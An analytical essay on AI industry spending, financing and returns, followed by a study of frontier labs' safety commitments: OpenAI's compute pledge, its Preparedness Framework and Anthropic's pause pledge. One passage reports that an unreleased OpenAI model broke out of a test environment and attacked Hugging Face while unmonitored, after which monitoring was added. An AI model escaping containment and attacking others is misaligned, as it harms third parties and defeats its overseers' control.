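The largest cloud companies together spent $154 billion on long-lived assets in 2023 and $416 billion in 2025. By mid-2026, analysts expected them to spend $777 billion that year. This growth is due partly to the AGI story and partly to ordinary demand for computing. The two are hard to separate because some of the biggest customers pay their bills with money they raised on the AGI story.

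### The fear of spending too little

Company leaders often defended the spending by comparing the risks of investing too little and too much. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater. He argued that Alphabet could use the equipment for its other services if demand came late. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta went further in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was the greater risk.

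This argument suits radical uncertainty because nobody has to put a probability on AGI to use it. But it sets no upper limit on spending. If a company would lose nearly everything by missing AGI, the argument supports spending $500 billion as strongly as $100 billion. Henry Blodget made much the same argument about internet shares in 1999. Pichai's version is stronger because a company with a search engine and a cloud business can reuse its servers until they are out of date.

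### The rise in spending

The yearly totals below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centres on a very large scale. The Alphabet figures up to 2025 come from Alphabet's annual report.

| Year | Largest cloud companies together | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | $32.3 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion | $52.5 billion |
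| 2025 | $416 billion | $91.4 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion (analysts' forecast) | $195–205 billion (company plan, July) |

Capital spending slipped a little between 2022 and 2023, so the construction boom began some time after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* estimates that spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown about 70 per cent a year since March 2023. S&P Global (2026) reports that the same five companies' share of capital spending by the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose from 13 per cent in 2020 to 30 per cent in 2025. Analysts expect it to reach 52 per cent by 2028.

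In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned more than $630 billion of capital spending for the year (Angelo, 2026). By the end of July, the total had risen to between $735 billion and $760 billion, if Microsoft's plan is counted on its old accounting basis.

| Company | Plan for 2026, February | Plan for 2026, July | Spent April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $54.2 billion |
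| Alphabet | Up to $185 billion | $195–205 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Meta | Up to $135 billion | $130–145 billion | $31.1 billion |
| Microsoft | No yearly figure | $190 billion, restated as $175 billion | $41 billion |

The four companies spent about $171 billion in the second quarter. Goldman (2026), a reporter at Fortune, had put their first-quarter spending at more than $130 billion.

Microsoft's lower July figure reflects an accounting change rather than a cut in investment. On the company's earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), the finance chief, Amy Hood, explained that it now expects its buildings to last 25 years instead of 15. Under accounting rules, more of its future data-centre leases will therefore fall outside capital spending. EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* reports that Amazon attributed its July increase to the rising cost of memory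 chips, so some of the extra $20 billion buys the same equipment at a higher price. Anyone who uses capital spending to measure conviction has to correct for both effects.

### Where the money came from

The frontier labs depended on outside investors from early on. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, and five months later announced a round of up to $40 billion at $300 billion. The clearest example of investment based on the AGI story was probably Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024. By March 2025 investors valued it at $30 billion, although it had no product and planned to sell nothing before building superintelligence.

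The labs then passed much of this money on to cloud companies through long contracts. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. Microsoft's backlog of signed but undelivered business grew 84 per cent in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion, but only 25 per cent excluding OpenAI. Those growth rates imply that OpenAI accounts for at least $217 billion of the backlog, or about a third.

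Chip makers and cloud companies also invested in their own customers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed data centres full of Nvidia's systems. Its rival AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI bought AMD's chips. In such a deal the supplier's money helps the customer place orders, which raise the supplier's revenue, and that revenue supports the share prices of both companies.

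Makers of telecoms equipment did something similar in the late 1990s, when they lent money to their customers and took losses when those customers failed. The AI deals mostly involve shares, so there is less debt to default on. But if a customer fails, a supplier that owns part of it still loses money on both the stake and the lost orders. Alphabet acknowledges this risk in its annual report. It has invested in companies and signed commercial deals with them at about the same time, and it warns that if such an investment loses value, it may have to reduce the revenue it expects from the deal.

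Rising valuations also increase the investors' reported profits. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter, including a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion that came mostly from its stake in the frontier lab Anthropic. Anthropic is also a large customer for Amazon's chips. Amazon's operations earned $27.5 billion. Amazon receives no cash from the gain until it sells shares.

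The largest companies long paid for their data centres out of their own earnings, but by 2026 this was becoming difficult. Epoch AI found that the five companies' cash spending on property and equipment was growing about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their operations was growing 23 per cent. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. This extrapolation does not allow for the revenue that new data centres may bring. Some companies reached that point sooner. Over the year to June 2026, Amazon spent $7.6 billion more than its operations brought in. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative in the second quarter for the first time since its shares were listed in 2004. Meta had $784 million left, according to Verdict.

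So the companies borrowed. Amazon raised $81.9 billion of long-term debt in the year to June 2026, up from $0.7 billion the year before. Alphabet raised $64.6 billion in 2025, nearly five times as much as in 2024, and spent less on share buybacks. Leases add obligations that are mostly not counted in capital spending. By the end of June, Meta had committed to $279 billion of future data-centre leases, about 50% more than three months earlier. Rivkin's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT:NASDAQ)*, an investment adviser's summary, puts Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun at $329 billion.

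Borrowing gives lenders a say in how long the spending can continue. A company that borrows to spend on AGI has to convince its lenders as well as its board, and lenders gain nothing extra if AGI arrives but lose money if the company cannot pay. Shareholders were also becoming more selective. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that a tacit agreement, in which the stock market rewarded lavish AI spending as long as revenue rose, was breaking down. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7 per cent the day after it raised its spending plan. A week later, Microsoft's shares rose 15 per cent, their best day since 2008, as Wealth Professional's *Big Tech's AI spending clouds the earnings picture* noted. Meta's had fallen more than 20 per cent in eleven trading days.

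### Demand that already exists

Much of this spending can be justified without AGI. Hood told investors in July 2026 that customer demand still exceeded Microsoft's capacity, and that customers quickly bought the extra capacity that became available during the quarter. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had grown 43 per cent in a year. Nearly 90 per cent of the company's cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier labs. Neither she nor the chief executive, Satya Nadella, used AGI to justify the spending in their prepared remarks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also expected to fall short of demand even after spending $220 billion, according to *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026).

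A shortage shows that the last batch of equipment has customers. It is weaker evidence about the next batch, which will be larger and will need customers for years. Signed contracts are evidence of future demand, but they are short compared with the life of the assets. Microsoft's backlog has an average duration of 2.3 years, while Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years and that of its buildings over up to 40. The later years of each server's life therefore depend on demand that customers have not yet contracted for.

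The customer's own source of money matters as well. When a hospital rents computing power to transcribe consultations, it pays from its budget and will go on paying if the transcripts save enough time. When a frontier lab rents the same machines to train a model, it may be paying with investors' money, and the order then lasts only as long as the investors' belief. From the cloud company's side both look like existing demand. Roughly speaking, the spending falls into three groups:

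- Capacity for customers who already pay out of their own income. This needs only the present level of AI to remain useful.
- Capacity for frontier labs. This needs investors to go on believing, or the labs' own revenue to catch up with their costs.
- Capacity that companies build ahead of any contract. This pays only if AI becomes much more useful, although it need not reach AGI.

Companies don't publish figures for these groups. Meta probably has the largest share of its spending in the last group, because it has no large cloud business to rent out its unused capacity. It already earns a return from using AI to improve its advertising, but outsiders can't separate that return from the rest of its revenue.

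Even if AI becomes much more powerful, some of these investments will fail because they depend on incompatible outcomes. Leicht gives two examples in *Bubble Politics*. Some investments assume that a few countries will host most of the world's AI computing, while others assume that every country will need its own. Investors have also bet both on model developers keeping most of the profit and on it going to the companies that build products on top of their models.

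### What the spending has to earn

A rough calculation shows how much revenue the investment needs. Suppose a company spends a sum C on equipment that lasts n years, and wants its money back with a yearly return of r. The equal yearly payment that achieves this is

C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Amazon is the best example because it publishes a figure for AI revenue. It spent $173 billion on property and equipment in the year to June 2026. If those assets last six years, Amazon needs about $40 billion a year (0.2296 × $173 billion) in cash after running costs to earn a 10 per cent return on them. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40 cents of every dollar of sales (an assumption, since Amazon does not publish the figure), it needs about $66 billion of revenue a year to cover that one year's spending.

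Amazon did not spend all of the $173 billion on AI, since it also builds warehouses. It attributes the $66 billion increase over the previous year primarily to AI, and that increase can serve as a low estimate of its AI spending. The table applies the same return and running costs to both sums and to the forecast for the whole group of cloud companies. It also shows the result if the equipment lasts only three years, which is Azhar and Warren's estimate for chips doing the most advanced work.

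| Capital | Yearly revenue needed, six-year life | Yearly revenue needed, three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| $66 billion (increase in Amazon's spending) | $25 billion | $44 billion |
| $173 billion (all of Amazon's spending) | $66 billion | $116 billion |
| $777 billion (largest cloud companies, 2026) | $297 billion | $521 billion |

In mid-2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud division, was earning AI revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year. Amazon's chip business was also earning more than $25 billion a year, though the two figures may overlap. AWS's AI revenue therefore covered the low estimate with a six-year life, but less than half of the high one. That revenue was more than doubling each year, and another doubling would bring it above $50 billion.

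The calculation makes the spending look harder to recover in some ways and easier in others. Buildings last much longer than six years, which lowers the revenue needed, and the calculation ignores AI's contribution to Amazon's shops and advertising. But it covers only one year's spending, and equipment from earlier years also has to earn a return. The $220 billion planned for 2026 is even larger. Chips also take up more of the total than the third or so that Azhar and Warren estimate for short-lived assets. Microsoft puts its short-lived share at roughly two thirds.

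For the whole group, $297 billion is about three quarters of the combined yearly revenue of AWS and Microsoft's entire cloud business. The railway investors of the 1840s needed revenue to grow tenfold in a few years. Cloud companies need less growth than that and their sales are already rising fast, so the comparison favours them. But their equipment has a much shorter useful life than a railway, so they have much less time to recover if their forecasts are wrong.

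### A boom that pays for something lasting

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), Ricardo Caballero, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the boom could leave the economy permanently richer even if revenue disappoints and share prices fall. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, investors put only negligible sums into the new technology while they learn about it. Caballero instead lets high valuations finance a great deal of construction, and then examines what happens to it.

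His argument begins with investment. Capital grows at the rate

ψ log q − δ

where q is the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it, ψ measures how strongly investment responds to that value, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Higher share prices therefore mean more data centres.

AI capital then does work that people used to do. Over a certain range, each additional unit is as productive as the last, because AI labour and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery expand together. More of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger part of it as they become richer. Their saving lowers the long-run interest rate, which in the model is

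R = ρ / (1 + θW)

Here W is the owners' wealth, ρ is their impatience to consume and θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth. A lower interest rate makes it worthwhile to keep a larger stock of capital, so the economy can settle at either a small or a large stock of AI capital. The large stock sustains itself if the economy stays above a threshold between the two, but the economy drifts back to the small stock if it falls below that threshold.

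Investors who price everything correctly will never cross the threshold from below, because while capital is scarce, the high price that would finance the crossing isn't justified. Something has to hold prices up in the meantime, and in Caballero's model that is a mistaken belief that AI capital earns an extra return. The belief fades as the evidence fails to confirm it. After t years it is

x = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

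where x₀ is the initial belief and h₀ is the speed at which investors learn. If they start by expecting an extra 6 percentage points a year and h₀ is 0.5, they expect 3 points after two years and 2 after four. If h₀ is 1, they are down to 2 points after only two years.

The outcome depends on how quickly capital is built relative to how quickly investors learn. If enough capital is in place before the belief becomes too weak, valuations still fall, but the capital stock keeps growing. If investors learn too quickly, prices crash and the capital stock gradually shrinks back to its starting level.

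Workers do fairly well whether or not the transition succeeds. Their share of national income falls as AI takes over tasks, but their wages end up higher if the transition succeeds and never drop below their starting level if it fails. The people who finance the boom carry the risk. They consume less while it lasts, receive lower returns than they expected, and then see the value of their holdings fall. If the transition succeeds, they at least end up owning part of a richer economy.

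The result for workers depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Wages hold up because AI always arrives with enough ordinary capital to keep people productive. The model has no unemployment and no banks, and its workers own no shares, whereas many real workers own shares in AI companies through their pension funds. Caballero describes his numbers as illustrative and does not estimate how close the real economy is to the threshold. Chips also age quickly, so owners have to keep replacing them to maintain the stock.

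In Caballero's model, share prices could fall after either a successful transition or a failed one, and the difference would show in whether companies keep replacing and adding to their equipment. The model's investors learn from evidence in the standard way, but more capital gets built when they learn slowly. The awkward implication for conviction narratives is that a group in a divided state, which keeps bad news out of mind for several years, might carry the economy across a threshold that careful investors would never reach. However, the model doesn't include accidents, so it leaves out the harm that ignoring danger could cause.

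### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

Investors' belief had one serious test before 2026. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for R1's base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of the chips. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in one day, reducing the company's value by about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The Nasdaq index fell 3 per cent. Shares in electricity producers that expected to supply data centres fell even further than Nvidia's, so investors evidently feared that AI would need less computing power than they had thought.

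R1 cast doubt on the AGI story's claims that greater capability requires ever larger data centres and that the leading company keeps most of the gains. It did not cast doubt on progress in AI.

Nadella replied the same day by invoking the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Nadella argued that people would use far more AI if it became cheaper. They may, but when the cost of a task falls by 90 per cent, total spending rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks, and in January 2025 nobody knew whether they would.

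Spending plans recovered within two weeks. Meta kept to the $60–65 billion it had announced just before the crash. On 4 February Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, well above analysts' expectations, and it went on to spend $91.4 billion. On 6 February Amazon indicated about $100 billion. Nvidia's share price took until June to regain its earlier level, and the wider market fell over tariffs in the meantime.

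The speed of the recovery is not good evidence that executives had thought the matter through, because they had prepared those budgets before R1 appeared and two weeks is very little time to redesign a construction programme. But the Jevons argument has held up well as an answer to the first doubt. In July 2026 Microsoft reported cutting the cost of the chips behind some of its AI features by more than 80 per cent, and it was still short of capacity. Leicht, who expects AI to progress quickly, regards the market's fall as an overreaction.

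The second doubt went largely unanswered. Cheap models can greatly increase the use of AI and still leave little profit for the company that trained the best one, because customers can switch. Microsoft now advertises that its customers can substitute one model for another. This is good for a company that rents out computers, but less good for a frontier lab whose investors are paying for a lasting lead.

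### Whether AGI is a sales argument

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, argues that talk of AGI serves mainly to keep investment flowing. In its view, if AGI always seems about to arrive, then current losses, technical limitations and the electricity that data centres use seem to matter little. The institute points out that companies rarely explain how AGI would solve the problems they say it will solve. It also cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as AI capable of generating $100 billion in profit. This makes AGI profitable by definition, because a system that couldn't generate that profit wouldn't count as AGI, however capable it was.

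The institute relies on a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers from early 2025, in which 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. That was a fair reason for doubt at the time. It is much weaker evidence about the models of mid-2026, which are far more capable, and companies can earn a great deal from systems that fall short of AGI. Customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, spent more in the second quarter of 2026 than in all earlier quarters combined. Microsoft had over 30 million paid subscriptions to its workplace assistant, and on its programming site GitHub an AI agent was involved in one of every three proposed code changes. These customers were paying for what AI could already do, although the figures come from the companies themselves and don't measure profit.

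The argument that AGI is a sales pitch explains the frontier labs better than the cloud companies. A lab with large losses has to persuade outsiders to fund it, and AGI is the reason it gives them. Alphabet and Microsoft paid for most of their early data centres from their own profits, which suggests that their executives believed the story, though they may have been wrong or may have spent the money for fear of falling behind their rivals. People can also sell a story they sincerely believe, as the railway insiders who put their own money into the boom seem to have done.

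The institute also argues that warnings about catastrophic AI promote the industry, because they portray its products as immensely powerful and encourage governments to treat AI as an arms race. When a company promises to pause before a model becomes dangerous, it does tell investors that it expects to build such a model. The promise may still be sincere, but the company can benefit from making it long before having to keep it. Conversely, advocates of safety rules have often used investment figures to show politicians that AI is serious. Leicht expects these advocates to lose credibility if the investments fail, even if the technology keeps improving.

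## OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research

In July 2023, seven months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI promised a large amount of computing power to a new safety team. Less than a year later the team had been disbanded, and people who knew its work told reporters that it had never received most of the computing power. Unlike a pledge to pause development, which can require nothing of a company for years, this pledge should have required OpenAI to start providing resources almost at once.

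### The wording of the promise

OpenAI called the team Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment research, led the team. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", using the industry's word for computing power. Leike wrote at the time that 20% "is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

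"Secured to date" limits the pledge to computing power OpenAI had bought or reserved by July 2023, excluding anything it acquired later. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how it would spread the 20 per cent over the four years. A person familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that even the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

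The difference is large for a fast-growing company. Suppose a lab has secured 100 units of yearly capacity and doubles it every year. Over four years it has 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units to use.

| Reading of the promise | Units over four years | Share of all capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything the lab has | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the original capacity, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
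| A fifth of one year's original capacity, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |

### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote in public posts that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. Goldman (2024) noted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would move its work into broader research. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures by late August, including that of the co-founder John Schulman.

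Leike's complaint is on the record, but it contains no figures. The more specific claims come from anonymous sources. About six told Fortune that OpenAI never allocated the promised computing power, and that the team instead got far less through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. All of them said the team never had close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OODA Loop summarises another anonymous account, from a team member who said OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

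Another figure, 1 to 2 per cent, comes from a New Yorker investigation, but the source used here is a short summary of it, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, so it deserves less weight than Fortune's interviews. If the figure is right, OpenAI's conduct fitted the pledge only if the pledge allowed it to leave most of the computing power until the fourth year, and OpenAI closed the team in the first year.

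In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. OpenAI replied that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The words "this effort" allow that reading, and the original announcement said that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI made the promise in the same sentence that announced the team, and most outsiders had connected the two. No published figures show how much computing power OpenAI has given to safety work since 2023. The four years end in July 2027, so on the loosest reading the company still has time to keep the promise.

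It is reasonably clear, then, that the team received far less than it expected. The reason is much less clear.

### The competitor clause of April 2025

OpenAI's other main safety commitment is its Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. The first version appeared in December 2023. The second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

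A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. OpenAI pledges to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

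The April 2025 version added a competitor clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
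- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning behind the clause is that withholding a dangerous system protects people less once a similar one is available elsewhere. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it does so only in part, because it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful rival, and a third lab with a similar clause could then adjust to both. Anthropic's policy has also had provisions about competitors. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. An internal group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

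There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used the clause. Since using it requires a public acknowledgement, this is some evidence that it has not. But rivals can also influence the decision without any announcement from OpenAI, because the internal group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, describes the new version as better organised but says it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

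### The framework's first serious test

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework appears to have still been in force in late 2026. Alongside it, OpenAI has had a second document since May 2026 that explains how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for practices that go beyond the law.

In summer 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a different model, Astra.

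According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and stopped many other jobs until they met stricter security rules. After an accident, it also introduced monitoring that uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is separate from the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI promised for safety research in 2023.

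This was a real sacrifice but not a halt, because Astra training that met the new rules continued. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, two weeks after promising a revision, it rated Astra Critical under the existing version (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Who was applying the policy is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

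### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of a race between AI developers, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its main parts. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, which measures how quickly it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is

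c − s

The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the hostility between teams. If e is 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. The leader chooses

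s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

To overtake, the second team must cut its safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better when s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader chooses the highest safety level at which its rival would not gain by overtaking.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, and e is 0.5. A's lead is 0.2, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. B gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if A wins. To overtake, B would have to cut its safety level below 0.2, which would gain it nothing. The result changes sharply with the lead:

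| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |

Information about rivals matters as well. If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, and any capability up to μ is equally likely, a team chooses s = c / (1 + e). Team A then chooses 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53, and the chance of disaster is 47 per cent. Discovering that B is only 0.2 behind raises it to 60 per cent, while discovering that B is 0.4 behind lowers it to 20 per cent. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose μ / 2e, again up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over every possible pair of capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

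| What the teams know | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors stressed that information tends to make a race more dangerous, and in every column the race is safest when teams have no information. But when teams already know their own skill, also knowing their rival's can make the race safer or more dangerous. A larger μ makes the race safer because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. Adding teams makes it more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the 67 per cent in the middle column rises to 83 per cent.

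### How a story changes the risk a lab accepts

Teams in the model know the size of the lead and the level of hostility, but a real lab has to guess at both, and it bases its guesses on the AGI story. Suppose A leads by 0.4, but both teams believe a story of a desperate race and think the lead is only 0.1. With e at 0.5, A chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.8. The chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent, even though the competition itself has not changed.

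The belief that a careful developer should lead raises e. Someone who thinks rivals are reckless regards a rival's victory as little better than a disaster, and in the model that person cuts more corners to prevent it. With a lead of 0.2, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent. People who worry a lot about AI may therefore accept more risk than people who don't care which company wins. OpenAI has for years held a version of the belief that a careful developer should lead, and argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities because advocating safety would not be enough.

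A belief that AGI is close also affects the incentive to develop it safely. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe developers pay more and move more slowly, and varies the number of steps to the prize. When the prize is near, developers who ignore safety tend to win because they have less time in which to suffer a setback.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of catastrophe may not restrain AI labs. If a lab is sure that a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, it faces the same catastrophe whether or not it goes first. The size of the harm then doesn't affect its choice, which depends only on the advantage of being first. This argument requires the lab to be sure about its rival, and a story can create that certainty without much evidence.

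### Whether the model's assumptions hold

In the model, safety work only slows a lab down. OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports this, since the company reported that its new security work came at great cost and delayed its frontier research. But much of that cost and delay arose because the company had too little security beforehand. A lab that skips monitoring, suffers a breach and then stops its training saves less time than the formula implies. Some safety research also improves the product. Leike worked on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that was more useful because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions.

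The 2023 pledge seems to have required only a modest sacrifice. If a lab's computing power doubles every year, permanently giving up a fifth of it puts the lab about four months behind. OpenAI promised only a fifth of a fixed amount. At that rate of growth, the promised share would be 5 per cent of its capacity after two years, a delay of less than a month. Four months can still matter in a close race. Chips were also scarce in 2023, so a product team would have felt the loss immediately.

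The assumption that only one team can win looks weaker. Several labs have sold competing models for years, and customers switch between them. If coming second is still profitable, labs have less to lose by falling behind and are under less pressure to cut corners. The best argument for the assumption is that AI may soon improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes permanent. Nobody knows whether it will, so a lab that acts on this argument is relying on a story about the future.

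*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly challenges the picture of a race between countries, arguing that racers overestimate the gains from winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each team in the 2016 model chooses once and cannot provoke or reassure the others, whereas real labs watch one another for years, which gives them a chance to cooperate. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that by September 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was calling on the industry to put egos and competition aside.

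### What competition leaves unexplained

Competition explains much of this case. OpenAI had a clear lead when it made the pledge, but by spring 2024 Google and Anthropic had models of similar quality. In the race model, a leader spends less on safety as its advantage shrinks. The April 2025 clause explicitly mentions competitors. Both changes happened while money was plentiful, which fits the prediction that commitments erode in booms and counts against the prediction that they last until a bust.

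Competition explains less well why the team apparently lacked computing power from the start, when OpenAI's lead was largest, or why the company volunteered such a large promise at all. A conviction narrative offers one explanation. With the pledge, OpenAI told anxious staff and possible recruits that it was dealing with the danger, and this may have eased doubts enough that nobody had to settle the budget. A simpler explanation, which needs no theory of emotion, is that the executives who announced the pledge never defined it, and other teams won the quarterly arguments over scarce chips.

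Belief in AGI also led people to different conclusions. In his farewell posts, Leike urged his colleagues to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the seriousness it deserved. He agreed with OpenAI's leaders about where the technology was going but drew the opposite conclusion about priorities. They seem to have differed in whether the danger still felt real to them when it competed with a product launch.

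The events of 2026 are better evidence that beliefs matter. The race had not eased, yet OpenAI slowed down after an accident showed that it had misjudged its own models. But the framework also required it to act, and any company would tighten security after such a breach, so a change of story was at most one of the causes. In an essay that September, Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, but he also wrote that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this argument circular. The argument could come from someone in an integrated state, who feels the doubt and still acts, or it could be a doubt-repelling story in which the answer to dangerous AI is always more AI. OpenAI's decision about its paused training run would be better evidence than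 the essay, particularly if a rival moved ahead before the safeguards were ready.

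## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, published the first pause pledge by a frontier lab in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. The pledge was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy, so changes to the pledge are much easier to trace than what happened to OpenAI's pledge of computing power.

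### How the pledge worked

The policy was a set of if-then commitments. Anthropic regularly tested its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The third level, ASL-3, includes measures against model theft and software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. If Anthropic could not implement the required safeguards in time, it had to pause development and release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

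Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined. In a post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected some later safeguards to be impossible for a single company to achieve, and had hoped that governments would recognize the danger by then and help. It had also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and that fixed requirements would lead its staff to develop safeguards faster. The most demanding part of the pledge therefore depended from the start on a political change that Anthropic could not achieve alone.

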